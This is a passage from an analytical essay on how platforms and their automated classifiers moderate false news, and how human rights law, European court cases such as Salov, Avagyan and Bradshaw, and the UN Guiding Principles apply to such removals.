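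Newer models may reduce mistakes. In one Meta test, large language models detected scammers impersonating celebrities better than the company's existing software and human reviewers did. But impersonation is easier to check than breaking news, because a company can usually establish which account belongs to the celebrity.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA requires platforms to explain each decision to restrict a post in a "statement of reasons" and to send a copy to a public database. This gives outside researchers a much larger source of data, but they cannot use it to check whether the decisions were right. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms, covering September 2023 to January 2024. They found that platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied 99% of them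 uniformly across the EU or the European Economic Area. A mistake about a post in one country therefore usually affects readers in all the others.

The statements contain no link to the post, so a researcher cannot read it and judge whether it was false. The platforms also supply the data, and some of it is contradictory. X reported to the database that people made all its moderation decisions, but acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools.

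New reporting templates, which took effect in July 2025, have not solved these problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' published reports. All eight platforms had faults in formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. Earlier studies it reviews found that platforms often chose broad categories and cited their terms of service without naming the exact rule, which makes removals for false news hard to isolate.

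### Languages with little training data

The database also does not record the language of posts, so researchers cannot use it to compare error rates between languages. Other evidence suggests that the differences may be large. EFF cites documents leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which say that the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the software deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. The figure concerns terrorism rather than false news, and it predates current models.

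One cause is poor training data. EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group. The report found errors, bias and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic, spoken in North Africa, and Kiswahili, spoken in East Africa. Companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages, and the languages were changing. If annotators misunderstand a local expression and label it as abuse, a classifier learns to flag it. If the test data contained the same wrong labels, the classifier would look accurate.

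Neither finding measures how often software mistakes true news in these languages for false news. The closest evidence is from the 2025 competition on claim matching, in which one system found relevant fact-checks less often when they could be in a different language from the post. Speakers of a language with few published fact-checks depend more on matches from other languages. A search that finds fewer relevant fact-checks can miss a rumour or the article that would have shown a post to be true.

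### False posts that stay up

A company can reduce its wrongful removals by removing less content overall. EMARKETER reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and took action on 5.1 million for bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million. These counts alone cannot show whether Meta removed fewer legitimate posts, missed more harmful ones, or both. Meta separately estimates how common violations are by sampling what users see, and it reported little change in most categories over the year, but those estimates depend on the same changing rules as the removals.

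Platforms' figures on the spread of false news also omit any false news that the platforms never found. TikTok reports that fewer than one in 10,000 views in the first half of 2025 went to videos that it later removed for harmful misinformation. The videos it removed for misinformation in the second half of the year had about 459 million views in the EU, although some of those removals were mistakes.

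Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measures how much misinformation remains visible on platforms. In October 2025, Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that also works for TikTok, collected about 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It drew a random sample of 500 posts for each platform and country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected, and professional fact-checkers judged whether they contained misinformation. Its *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the estimated prevalence of misinformation was broadly the same as in the first round.

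That consistency makes a chance result less likely, but a sample of 500 posts still leaves some uncertainty. If 10% of a random sample of that size were misinformation, the true share would probably lie between about 7% and 13%. Some of the false posts may have been harmless ones that the platform allowed, so the study does not measure how often platforms failed to enforce their rules. Because it covers only posts that stayed up, it also cannot show how many true posts the platforms removed.

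### Measuring both errors with the same sample

An auditor needs to estimate both precision and recall to find out how well a platform performs. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" in the DSA this way. When a platform looks for illegal posts, each false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each missed post is a failure to protect people from harm. A single accuracy figure would not show which error the platform makes more often.

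Precision is fairly easy to estimate from a sample of removed posts. Recall is harder because the auditor must also find rule-breaking posts among the millions that the platform left up. In the earlier example with the stricter threshold, 40,000 of the 9,890,500 posts left online are false, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 12 false posts.

Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling, in which the auditor uses a classifier to group posts with similar scores and samples each group separately. In the example, 475,500 of the remaining posts scored between the two thresholds, and 30,000 of them are false. The other 9,415,000 scored lower, and only 10,000 of them are false. An auditor who labels 1,000 posts from the higher-scoring group would find about 63 false ones, which implies about 30,000 in the whole group. Among 2,000 posts from the lower-scoring group, the auditor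 would find about two, which implies roughly 10,000. Since the platform caught 60,000 false posts and missed about 40,000, its recall is about 60%.

An auditor using a simple random sample would need to label about 6,500 posts, instead of 3,000, to be equally certain of the number missed. Some uncertainty remains because a few posts from the low-scoring group have a large effect on the estimate. If the auditor found four false posts there instead of two, estimated recall would fall to about 55%.

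Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulations and then estimated recall for part of Reddit. They found that the DSA's wording allows several ways of calculating recall, so regulators would still need to specify which posts and rules to include. An auditor could also sample each language separately, so that good results in English do not hide poor ones in Kiswahili.

The results depend on who labels the posts and what standard they use. Company staff who apply only company rules would still say it was correct to remove a post that contradicted the health ministry. An independent auditor could label each post twice, once under the company's rules and once under human rights law. Labelling posts about breaking news also takes time. An auditor might have to wait a month for the hospital's records before labelling the nurse's post.

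## Whether a statement may be restricted because it is false

An auditor who labels removed posts under human rights law must decide how to treat a post whose only fault is that it is false. On the orthodox view, a government may never restrict a statement solely because it is false. The European Court of Human Rights has usually reached results consistent with this view but has not adopted it as a rule. In 2025 the Court held that governments may have a duty to protect elections from foreign disinformation.

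### The argument that falsity is not enough

The standard argument is that the Covenant has a closed list of legitimate aims for restricting expression, and protecting truth is not on it. Falsity alone therefore never justifies a restriction, on this view, and the government must link the false statement to a threat to a listed interest.

The list of permitted grounds for restricting speech constrains governments less than it seems to, because "public order" and "the rights of others" are so broad that a government can nearly always cite one of them. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the link between a false statement and harm must be.

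In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee ruled out general bans on "an erroneous opinion or an incorrect interpretation of past events". This passage concerns laws that punish opinions about history, so it does not directly cover a false report about a hospital. Helm and Nasu nevertheless cite it in *Regulatory Responses to 'Fake News' and Freedom of Expression* (2021) for the wider rule that falsity alone cannot justify a restriction.

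In March 2017, the free-expression experts of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission issued a Joint Declaration on "fake news". It called on states to abolish general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news". The experts objected to broad and vague laws, so a narrow ban on lies about the date of an election could be compatible with the declaration. They also wanted state officials to stop spreading claims that the officials knew, or should have known, were false.

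Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye as the UN's expert on freedom of expression, wrote in her 2021 report on disinformation that prohibiting false information is not in itself a legitimate aim. She would reserve criminal law for the gravest cases, such as incitement to violence. None of these documents is binding, and Helm and Nasu point out that some countries with strict laws on falsehood, including Singapore, have not joined the Covenant.

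The European Court of Human Rights considered a clearly false story in *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005). During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer acting for a rival candidate, had eight copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died of a heart condition caused by alcohol and that a lookalike had replaced him. Salov discussed the story with a few people. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with voters' rights and gave him a suspended five-year sentence and a fine. He also lost his licence to practise law.

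Kuchma was alive, and the Court described the article as a false statement of fact, but it still found that Ukraine had violated Article 10. Salov had not written the article and doubted it himself, and the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive anyone. The Court held that people may discuss and pass on information "even if it is strongly suspected that this information might not be truthful", because otherwise they could not talk about questionable claims in the media. The same reasoning would help the neighbour who believed the invented story about a closed polling station and warned her friends.

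In *Salov*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ukraine had a legitimate aim, which it described as "providing the voters with true information". The phrase is probably shorthand for the rights of others, which are on the list of legitimate aims, although it sounds like treating truth as an aim in itself, which fits the orthodox argument badly. The Ukrainian government had argued that it was protecting other people's right to choose a president in a fair vote, and the Court said it agreed. Judge Mularoni took the falsehood more seriously than her colleagues did, and found a violation only because the penalty was so severe.

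### The salon owner's comments on COVID-19

Mariya Avagyan ran a nail salon in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, and advertised it on an Instagram account with 2,600 followers. In May 2020 she wrote on the account that Krasnodar and the surrounding region had no reported cases of coronavirus, and asked readers to think about why the government would need this. One person liked the comment. Another replied that there were confirmed cases. Avagyan answered that people were afraid to speak up, and that money was available for recording coronavirus as a cause of death.

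Five days after the first comment, the police printed out the exchange and charged Avagyan with spreading untrue information. For this to be an offence, the information had to be socially important and create a risk to health, public order or other specified interests, and the speaker had to know that it was untrue and present it as a reliable report. The judge convicted her because she had produced no evidence that the virus was absent from the region, and imposed the minimum fine of 30,000 roubles, about €390. No prosecutor took part in the trial. The appeal court took the region's anti-epidemic rules as evidence that she was wrong.

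In *Avagyan v. Russia* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 10. They objected most strongly to how the Russian courts had established guilt. Those courts had neither asked what Avagyan believed nor considered her explanation that she had relied on online media. By making her prove her claim, they had turned an offence of deliberate lying into "strict liability for unproven statements".

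The judges also thought it unreasonable to expect Avagyan, who was not a journalist or a medical authority, to verify claims as a newspaper would. Her comment drew little attention and another user promptly contradicted it, yet the Russian courts never examined whether it could realistically have endangered anyone. It concerned the accuracy of official statistics in a health emergency, which was a matter of public interest, and information about the virus was changing quickly at the time. The fine was a heavy burden for a small business owner and could discourage others from speaking. The Court ordered Russia to pay her about €12,400, including the amount of the fine, and found a separate violation of her right to a fair trial because there had been no prosecutor.

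The Court decided the case on necessity and did not condemn the offence itself. It accepted that fighting false information about COVID-19 could in principle serve public health, and assumed for the sake of argument that Russia had a legitimate aim. It described the elements of the offence as a high threshold, presumably meant for the most serious disinformation. De Naeyer (2025), in *Avagyan v. Russia*, concludes that a similar law could survive a challenge if it covered only the worst cases and national courts applied it carefully.

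A reader's comment under the article objects that the judgment omits the part of the Russian provision that limits the offence to conduct that is not a crime, and that Russia's Criminal Code covers graver cases of false information. If so, the legislature did not intend this offence for the most serious disinformation. The commenter also argues that "no reported cases" is a claim of fact, not a criticism of official secrecy. That is a fair objection to the Court's generous reading of the post, but it would not justify the conviction, because the Russian courts had not proved what Avagyan knew or that her comment had created a risk.

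Three of the seven judges wanted a broader ruling. They argued that governments "should not act as arbiters of 'truth' in public debates", and that a power to punish untrue statements does not pursue a legitimate aim even when public health is at stake. They would still let governments act against deliberate campaigns that directly threaten public safety, such as malicious instructions about fake cures. To apply that exception, a court would have to decide that the cure was fake.

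In the earlier case of *Bielau v. Austria* (2024), the Court found no violation when Austria imposed a suspended disciplinary fine on a doctor who had published anti-vaccination claims on his professional website. De Naeyer explains that patients could expect a doctor to know better and that the evidence for vaccination was overwhelming. Avagyan, by contrast, was a layperson writing about a new virus. The doctor's claims were scientifically untenable, but their link to his medical practice gave Austria a reason to act beyond their falsity.

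### Official denials as proof of falsity

The Russian courts went further in the cases that led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), which combined more than 160 applications. On the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the media regulator told news outlets to use only official Russian sources. Within nine days, parliament had passed a law against knowingly spreading false information about the armed forces.

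The newspaper Novaya Gazeta received fines of 300,000 to 350,000 roubles under the provision used against Avagyan, for offences that included calling the invasion a war. The artist Aleksandra Skochilenko received a seven-year prison sentence for replacing five supermarket price tags with messages about the war, one of which reported the bombing of an art school in Mariupol where people were sheltering. The opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza received 25 years on three charges, including treason. To show that his statements about the bombing of civilians were false, the trial court relied on a Russian General Staff document that denied the army had used prohibited methods.

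The European Court found that the Russian courts had relied on official denials alone and had not tried to assess whether reports of war crimes were accurate or whether people had shared them in good faith. The Court also doubted that Russia's aim was really to protect national security, because it could not see how pacifist slogans or independent reporting threatened that security. But it again did not decide whether the penalties had a legitimate aim, and held that they were unnecessary in any case. It later found a violation in *Google v. Russia*, which concerned penalties on a platform.

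An automated system that gave most weight to official statements could repeat the Russian courts' mistake, even if nobody intended it to censor. It could label a true report of an army's crimes "refuted" because the ministry had denied it.

The Court accepted a legitimate aim in *Salov*, assumed one in *Avagyan*, and expressed doubts in *Novaya Gazeta* but left the question open. The claim that truth is not a legitimate aim did not decide any of these cases. The governments lost because they could not justify the penalties, so the judgments leave more room for laws against false news than Khan or the three judges in *Avagyan* would allow. The two judgments against Russia are weak guides to how the Court would treat a careful prosecution, because the Russian courts had barely examined the evidence. In June 2025, De Naeyer listed similar COVID-19 cases against Latvia and Bulgaria that were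 awaiting judgment.

### A system that never makes a mistake about truth

Suppose a government obtains a system that can always tell whether a factual claim is true, including the claim about oxygen in the nurse's hospital, and that does not flag jokes or opinions. The government orders platforms to remove every claim the system marks as false. Platforms that relied on the system would no longer remove true posts.

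The order would still violate freedom of expression. It would require platforms to remove a post that gives the wrong year for a hospital's opening, and another that exaggerates the size of a fish someone caught. The government could not name a listed interest that either post threatens, so it would have no legitimate aim in restricting them, even though the system proves they are false.

*Salov* comes close to a real version of this experiment. The story was undoubtedly false, so a perfect system would not have helped the prosecution, and Salov still won. Such a system would not have been enough to sustain the case against Avagyan either. Even with proof that Krasnodar had cases of COVID-19, the Russian courts would have had to establish what she knew and whether her comment was likely to harm anyone.

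A more powerful system might also predict harm. The government could then have a legitimate aim, which would be to prevent that harm rather than to remove falsehoods. True posts can be harmful too. If the nurse's warning sent hundreds of frightened patients to another hospital, it might do more damage than most lies. Although falsity cannot supply the aim, it can help show a court that a restriction is proportionate, because readers usually lose less when a harmful lie is removed than when a harmful truth is.

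Perfect accuracy might also make removal harder to justify, because a government that could prove a post false could publish the proof instead, which would interfere less with expression. The best reply is that the proof might not persuade the people most at risk. Psychological research reviewed by Helm and Nasu finds that people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and look for faults in information that does not. They also rate an expert as less knowledgeable when the expert disagrees with their outlook. But some corrections do work, so the government would need evidence that correcting the particular falsehood would fail to persuade those people.

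### The duty to protect elections

The thought experiment assumes that a falsehood does not harm people's rights merely by being false. One could object that readers have a right to receive information, so every falsehood harms the rights of others, whose protection is one of the listed aims. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that disinformation could interfere with the right to receive information, but added that measures against disinformation could too. If every falsehood counted as harming its readers' rights, the list of aims would no longer limit which falsehoods may be restricted. The Court instead looked for damage to a more specific right, the right to vote in a free election.

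Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, three members of the British parliament, believed that Russia had interfered in British votes and that the government had neither investigated properly nor put adequate protections in place. They relied on two parliamentary reports, published in 2019 and 2020. The government thought it almost certain that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by amplifying leaked documents online. The prime minister declined to order an independent investigation, and the British courts refused to hear a challenge to that decision.

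The three politicians relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention, which requires free elections to the legislature. The Court had already held that this article can create positive obligations. In an earlier case about biased television coverage of Russia's 2003 parliamentary election, it held that the state had a duty to open the media to different viewpoints, which called for more speech rather than restrictions on it. The Court did not find that Russia had breached this duty.

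In *Bradshaw* the Court extended these obligations to interference from abroad. If a hostile state's actions create a real risk of destroying the essence of people's electoral rights, a government may have to take measures to protect the election and keep those measures under review. It has no separate duty to investigate every credible allegation, but it could breach the article if it flagrantly failed to investigate and therefore could not protect voters.

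The Court then gave governments wide latitude to choose their measures. It found no international agreement on what works, and noted that the effect of disinformation on votes is hard to assess. It also saw "a very fine line between addressing the dangers of disinformation and outright censorship". Measures must not interfere disproportionately with expression, especially before an election, and courts must consider the risk that a government will use such measures to influence its own election.

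The Court unanimously found no violation, although the United Kingdom's early response had shortcomings. The two parliamentary inquiries had been thorough, and three new laws had followed. These required online campaign material to identify its promoter, restricted spending by outside campaigners, created an offence of foreign interference, and obliged platforms to act against that offence. De Naeyer (2026) reports in *The Bradshaw Show* that the Court later refused to refer the case to its Grand Chamber, which rehears exceptional cases, so the judgment is final.

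Critics think the Court asked too little. The applicants called the British measures "too little, too late". De Naeyer observes that governments must now do something about foreign interference, but that the Court largely left undefined what they must do. Judge Jakab, who agreed with the result, wanted the Court to distinguish between measures the Convention forbids, those it permits and those it requires. He suggested that some of the British reforms might be compulsory. He also listed options that governments should consider, such as showing users whether a post comes from a real person or a bot, delaying posts to slow their spread, and banning political advertisements aimed at narrow groups. He did not think the Convention required any particular option, but he would require governments to weigh the options openly and update their rules regularly.

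The criticism has some force, because a duty that a government breaches only by damaging the essence of the right will rarely require it to act. But the evidence would not have supported a much more detailed duty. One of the parliamentary committees the applicants relied on had thought it difficult, if not impossible, to assess the impact of Russia's efforts. Jakab's duty to consider options avoids this problem, since a court could enforce it without deciding which measure works best.

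*Bradshaw* gives little support to removing posts because they are false. The applicants had complained in the British courts about five gaps in the law, including the lack of a ban on foreign donations and the lack of rules on who pays for online advertisements. None concerned a duty to remove false posts. The British measures that the Court praised mostly regulated who was campaigning, who was paying and whether a foreign power was involved.

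### The case for narrow criminal penalties

Helm and Nasu accept that falsity alone is not enough to justify restricting a statement. After comparing corrections, the removal or blocking of content, and criminal penalties, however, they conclude, unlike most defenders of free expression, that a carefully limited criminal offence can be both effective and lawful. The threat of punishment may discourage people from creating false stories, whereas corrections and removal only deal with a story once it exists. Prevention matters because false beliefs are hard to dislodge.

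Helm and Nasu infer that some prosecutions for false information are permissible from *Paraga v. Croatia* (2001), in which the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that such prosecutions may "in certain circumstances" go beyond what the Covenant permits. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show which prosecutions the Covenant permits. They think that an offence is more likely to be clear enough if it requires malicious intent and harm, and that the accused must be able to contest the claim that a statement is false. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the research, they also think such restrictions should come from government, not from platforms.

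A prosecution under an offence like this could meet the three-part test more fully than an automated removal. The prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker knew the story was false and that it threatened a listed interest. Software that removes a post because it resembles an old rumour establishes neither. In a prosecution, the speaker could also answer the charge, and a judge would give reasons that a higher court could review.

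But a criminal penalty harms the speaker much more than the removal of a post does. A person whose post is removed can usually write another, whereas Salov lost his profession and Skochilenko received seven years in prison. *Tackling the 'Fake' Without Harming the 'News'* (Keton, 2021) introduces a series of papers that look for alternatives to criminal penalties, because a growing number of governments are passing repressive laws against false news.

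*Avagyan* also shows a weakness in Helm and Nasu's proposal. As written, the Russian offence required nearly everything they recommend, including knowledge that the information was untrue and a specific risk of harm, but the Russian courts ignored most of these requirements. Narrow wording protects speakers only if judges are independent enough to acquit when the government has not proved its case. The wording did help Avagyan in Strasbourg, because the European Court could compare the Russian courts' reasoning with Russian law, but that took nearly five years.

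Helm and Nasu make a stronger point about harm. The UN Human Rights Committee's demand for a specific threat is hard to meet, because false news often does damage gradually, through thousands of posts that each have little effect. A government may be unable to show that any one post endangered public health, even if together they lowered vaccination rates. Courts could accept weaker evidence of harm from each post, but then almost any falsehood about vaccines could be restricted. Acting against the organised campaign would be safer, as the United Kingdom did with its offence of foreign interference, but this does not help when thousands of unconnected people share the same false claim because they believe it.

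The Court has yet to decide whether a well-drafted offence of deliberate disinformation is compatible with Article 10. De Naeyer reads *Bradshaw* as implicitly approving the new British offences because the Court listed them without criticism, but this gives too much weight to the Court's silence. The applicants wanted the government to do more, and none of them had been prosecuted under the new laws.

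### What governments may do under both lines of cases

A restriction is easiest to justify against the man who invented the story about a closed polling station. He knew it was false and wanted to keep opponents from voting, so a government could argue that restricting his post protects the rights of others. It would still have to show that the post was capable of keeping people from voting, which it could not do if nobody saw the post until the day after the election. If a hostile state spread the story as part of a large campaign, the government might even have a duty to respond, though it could choose how.

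His neighbour posted the same words but believed them. *Salov* and *Avagyan* would make it very hard to justify punishing her. Both cases concerned penalties on a speaker, so they do not settle whether a government could require a platform to remove her post. Her honesty is a strong reason not to fine her, but it does not make the post any less likely to keep her friends at home. Removal would also harm her much less than a conviction. A court could therefore accept a narrow order to remove the post shortly before the vote and still protect her from punishment.

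The nurse is in a stronger position. A health ministry could not treat its own denial as proof that she was wrong, or fine her because she could not prove that the oxygen had run out. It would need evidence about her hospital that night and a reason to think that her warning endangered people. The government could not restrict the post with the wrong opening year, no matter how certain the error was.

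Software could give the polling station story the same score in both posts because the wording is identical. That score may help a government show that the story is false. To justify a restriction, the government also needs facts that the score does not provide, namely when the polls close, how many voters will see the post, and whether a correction would reach them in time.

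## What human rights law asks of companies

Platforms usually remove false news under their own rules, without a government order. The three-part test does not bind them when they do so, because only states can join the human rights treaties. If a platform removes the nurse's post about oxygen, she may be able to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about her government, but not about Meta or TikTok.

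### The Guiding Principles and binding law

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor the UN had appointed to study the subject, wrote them. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and both should make sure that victims can get a remedy. Ruggie used the word "responsibility" for companies because human rights treaties place no legal duty on them.

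A company that follows the Principles publishes a commitment to human rights and carries out due diligence. It looks for ways its activities could harm people's rights, consults the people affected, acts on what it finds and reports the results. For example, before a platform lets software remove claims about shortages, it should test how often the software flags true reports in each language. A company that has caused harm should help to repair it. The Principles apply to companies of every size, but a small forum can take less elaborate measures than Meta.

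No court can enforce the Principles, but courts and regulators can enforce duties created by national or EU law, such as Article 14 of the Digital Services Act. *Regulating content moderation on social media to safeguard freedom of expression* (Grippo, 2024) explains that the Act lets platforms write their own terms. But they must apply those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A platform that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike the Principles, which apply everywhere, the Act covers only services offered in the EU.

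### Kaye's proposal

In his 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, Kaye proposed that companies base their content rules on human rights law. They would write its principles into their terms of service, and their removals would have to meet the same standards of legality, legitimacy and necessity as a state's restrictions. He thought national laws unsuitable for companies with users all over the world, and found the companies' own appeals to the needs of a "community" vague and self-serving. He also argued that a company that holds itself to human rights law is in a better position to refuse when a government tells it to remove criticism.

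Kaye wanted companies to meet the legality standard by publishing examples and a kind of "case law" showing how they interpret their rules. To show necessity, they would explain when they use milder measures, such as warnings. He asked for rigorous audits of automated tools, because software handles context poorly and may reflect the assumptions of the company's home country. He also recommended an independent, industry-wide "social media council" to hear users' complaints, modelled on the councils that hear complaints against newspapers.

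Kaye warned that blocking websites or removing particular posts to counter disinformation could seriously interfere with free expression, and that some measures could threaten independent news sources and satire. He also opposed laws that make companies the judges of what is legal, and said governments should restrict content only through an order from an independent court.

### The Oversight Board

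The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is the best-known attempt to apply human rights law to a company's rules. Meta created it and funds it through a trust. The Board selects a small number of disputes about posts on Meta's platforms and asks whether Meta followed its own rules. It then applies the three-part test to Meta's rule as if the rule were a law.

In one case, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook in January 2022 that the Taliban had announced the reopening of girls' schools. Meta removed the report under its ban on praising dangerous organisations. The Board accepted that the ban had a legitimate aim, preventing violence. But it overturned Meta's decision because it found the rule on "praise" unclear and the removal of a news report on a matter of public interest unnecessary.

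Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules or staffing and to its general policy opinions, which include one on COVID-19 misinformation, but it does not have to follow them. San Martín (2023), a member of the Board, recounts in *Meta's Oversight Board* that the Urdu review queue had fewer than 50 reviewers in mid-2022, and that the Board called for more investment. The ruling required Meta to leave one newspaper report online, but Meta could decide whether to hire more Urdu speakers.

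The Board also reviews very few of Meta's decisions. It issues at most a few dozen full rulings a year, while San Martín cites Meta's estimate that, at the end of 2021, Meta attempted to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. The Board can show that a rule is unclear or that a team is too small, but Meta's software and reviewers decide almost every case.

### Objections to applying the test to companies

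Some supporters of Kaye's proposal doubt that it can achieve everything he hoped. In *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), Sander examines several objections and sees three benefits. Human rights law would give companies a structured way to make rules instead of reacting to each scandal, lead them to examine a moderation system's effects from the design stage onwards, and give them and their critics a common vocabulary.

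One objection is that the legitimate aims in Article 19 are public interests, which a government can claim to represent but a company cannot. Sander agrees that companies are poorly placed to judge threats to national security or public order, and thinks they should rely on those aims only under a legal order from a state. But he argues that most of companies' common rules serve public health or the rights of others. He counts a company's freedom to design its service among those rights, so a site for dog photographs, for example, may remove pictures of cats.

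This reply answers the objection but weakens the test, because nearly any rule has a legitimate aim if a company's business plans count as one. A website about the history of hospitals could delete the post with the wrong opening year to keep its pages accurate, although a government could not order it to. The outcome then depends almost entirely on necessity, which Sander would apply more strictly to large, general platforms than to small, specialised ones. He thinks dominant platforms should remove only a few narrowly defined kinds of content, because their users have few comparable places to speak.

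Companies also have rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law, for instance, barred them from removing posts for their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. A US law requiring Facebook to run its main feed according to Article 19 would therefore probably be unconstitutional.

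*Moody* is a strong objection to compelling companies to follow human rights law, but it does not affect Kaye's proposal as a voluntary standard, because choosing to follow that law is also an editorial choice. The decision may also protect automated moderation less than it protects human editing. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice if it uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful, but the Court did not answer her question. In Europe, Grippo treats companies' property rights and freedom of enterprise as interests to weigh against users' freedom of expression.

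Another objection is that the standards are too general to decide hard cases. In 2021 the Board reviewed Meta's removal of a Dutch video in which a child met adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, a traditional character often portrayed in blackface. The majority upheld the removal because, as San Martín explains, it reasoned that an accumulation of such posts creates an environment in which people are more likely to tolerate violence. A minority applied the same test but saw too little evidence linking this video to any harm.

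The majority also accepted a looser link to harm than the direct and immediate link that the UN Human Rights Committee requires governments to show. Kaye had expected that companies might restrict hateful expression without a clear link to harm, and asked them to explain their reasons and show that the restriction was necessary. If companies may treat false news the same way, they could remove vaccine rumours because of their combined effect, even where a government could not show that any one post was dangerous.

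Sander replies that human rights law does not always give a single answer, and that it is useful partly because it makes companies justify their decisions openly. This defence is reasonable, since judges also disagree, as they did over legitimate aims in *Avagyan*. But a platform cannot debate every post. It has to turn the test into instructions for software and reviewers, which Sander considers arguably the biggest challenge. A company can apply the test to a rule, to the score at which software removes a post, and to the error rate it will accept. It can then examine individual posts closely when users appeal.

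The final objection is that human rights language may make private power look more legitimate than it is. Sander warns that companies could use it to present minor reforms as an alternative to deeper changes. Meta's conduct in 2025 gives some support to this worry. Meta already had a human rights policy and an Oversight Board when it relaxed its rules and ended its American fact-checking programme that January. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without telling the public what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done, but the Board could not make Meta reverse them.

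### Recent positions of the Council of Europe and the UN

Sander expects companies to resist the Principles when profits are at stake and thinks some government regulation will be needed. European and UN bodies now largely agree, although they want governments to regulate how companies make decisions rather than which lawful opinions they allow.

In January 2025 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, adopted a resolution based on Grippo's report. The resolution calls on governments to require social media companies to uphold users' fundamental rights when writing and applying their rules. PACE's *Reviewing legislation to better safeguard the right to freedom of expression* adds that such regulation should not discourage free speech or impose the views of those in power.

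In April 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its member governments, adopted the recommendation *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators*. It states that platforms "must neither cause nor contribute to adverse human rights impacts", which is close to the wording of the Guiding Principles. Like the Principles, the recommendation is not binding. It allows governments to hold platforms accountable for the procedures they use to enforce their own terms, but it says governments should not use general duties on platforms to restrict particular lawful content without a proper basis in law. For example, a government could require TikTok to explain why it removed the nurse's post, but should not use a vague duty of safety to make TikTok remove lawful posts about shortages.

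Khan, the UN's expert, took a similar position. A summary of her views, *SR on Freedom of Opinion and Expression* (2025), calls for regulation "not to control content" but to make companies meet their human rights obligations, including due diligence. In her final report, from June 2026, she recommended independent oversight and human rights impact assessments, according to GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'* reports that she was also worried about the growing convergence of state and corporate power. This is a reason for caution about any regulation, because a government that supervises a platform's procedures also gains chances to influence what the platform removes.

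### When a platform removes a true post

Suppose a platform removes the nurse's true warning under its rule against incorrect claims about shortages. No government requested the removal, and it is lawful in her country. It is not obvious whether anyone has violated her right to freedom of expression.

People who see the removal of the nurse's warning as a private choice would say that nobody has violated her right to freedom of expression, because she accepted the platform's terms, the company has its own right to decide what it publishes, and she can post the warning elsewhere. They are right that the company has not violated the Covenant.

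People who stress the state's duty to protect would ask what her government did. A state's positive obligations extend to private acts, so a government can violate her right by failing to protect it. It is harder to say how much protection the government owes her. In *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre had stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because they could still campaign in other ways. It left open whether a state might have to step in if a private owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of the right.

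On that reasoning, the nurse would probably lose if she could call a newspaper or use another platform. She would have a better case in a country where most people depend on a single platform. San Martín describes agreements under which mobile operators let customers use certain platforms without paying for data but charge them for the rest of the internet. The European Court might also treat a dominant platform differently from a shopping centre.

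The view based on the state's duty describes the law more accurately, but it would help the nurse only in fairly extreme circumstances. The Guiding Principles offer her more, at least on paper. The removal harmed her freedom of expression, so the company should restore her post and find out what went wrong. The company would have neglected its responsibility if it had never checked how often its software removes true reports, or if it gave her no way to object. A single mistake would not prove neglect, since Sander accepts that some errors are unavoidable. In the EU, careless enforcement could also breach Article 14 of the DSA. The removal would then be unlawful after all, and she could use the Act's appeal procedures.

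Patients who travelled to the hospital that night because they never saw her warning might have been harmed more than she was. But *Akdeniz*, the case about Turkey's reporting ban, suggests that they would struggle to bring a claim, because the removal affected them only indirectly.

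## Whether rules against false news are clear enough for machines to enforce

The nurse should be able to find out what the rules forbid before she posts her warning. The legality requirement of the three-part test therefore calls for public, precise rules and for limits on the discretion of those who enforce them.

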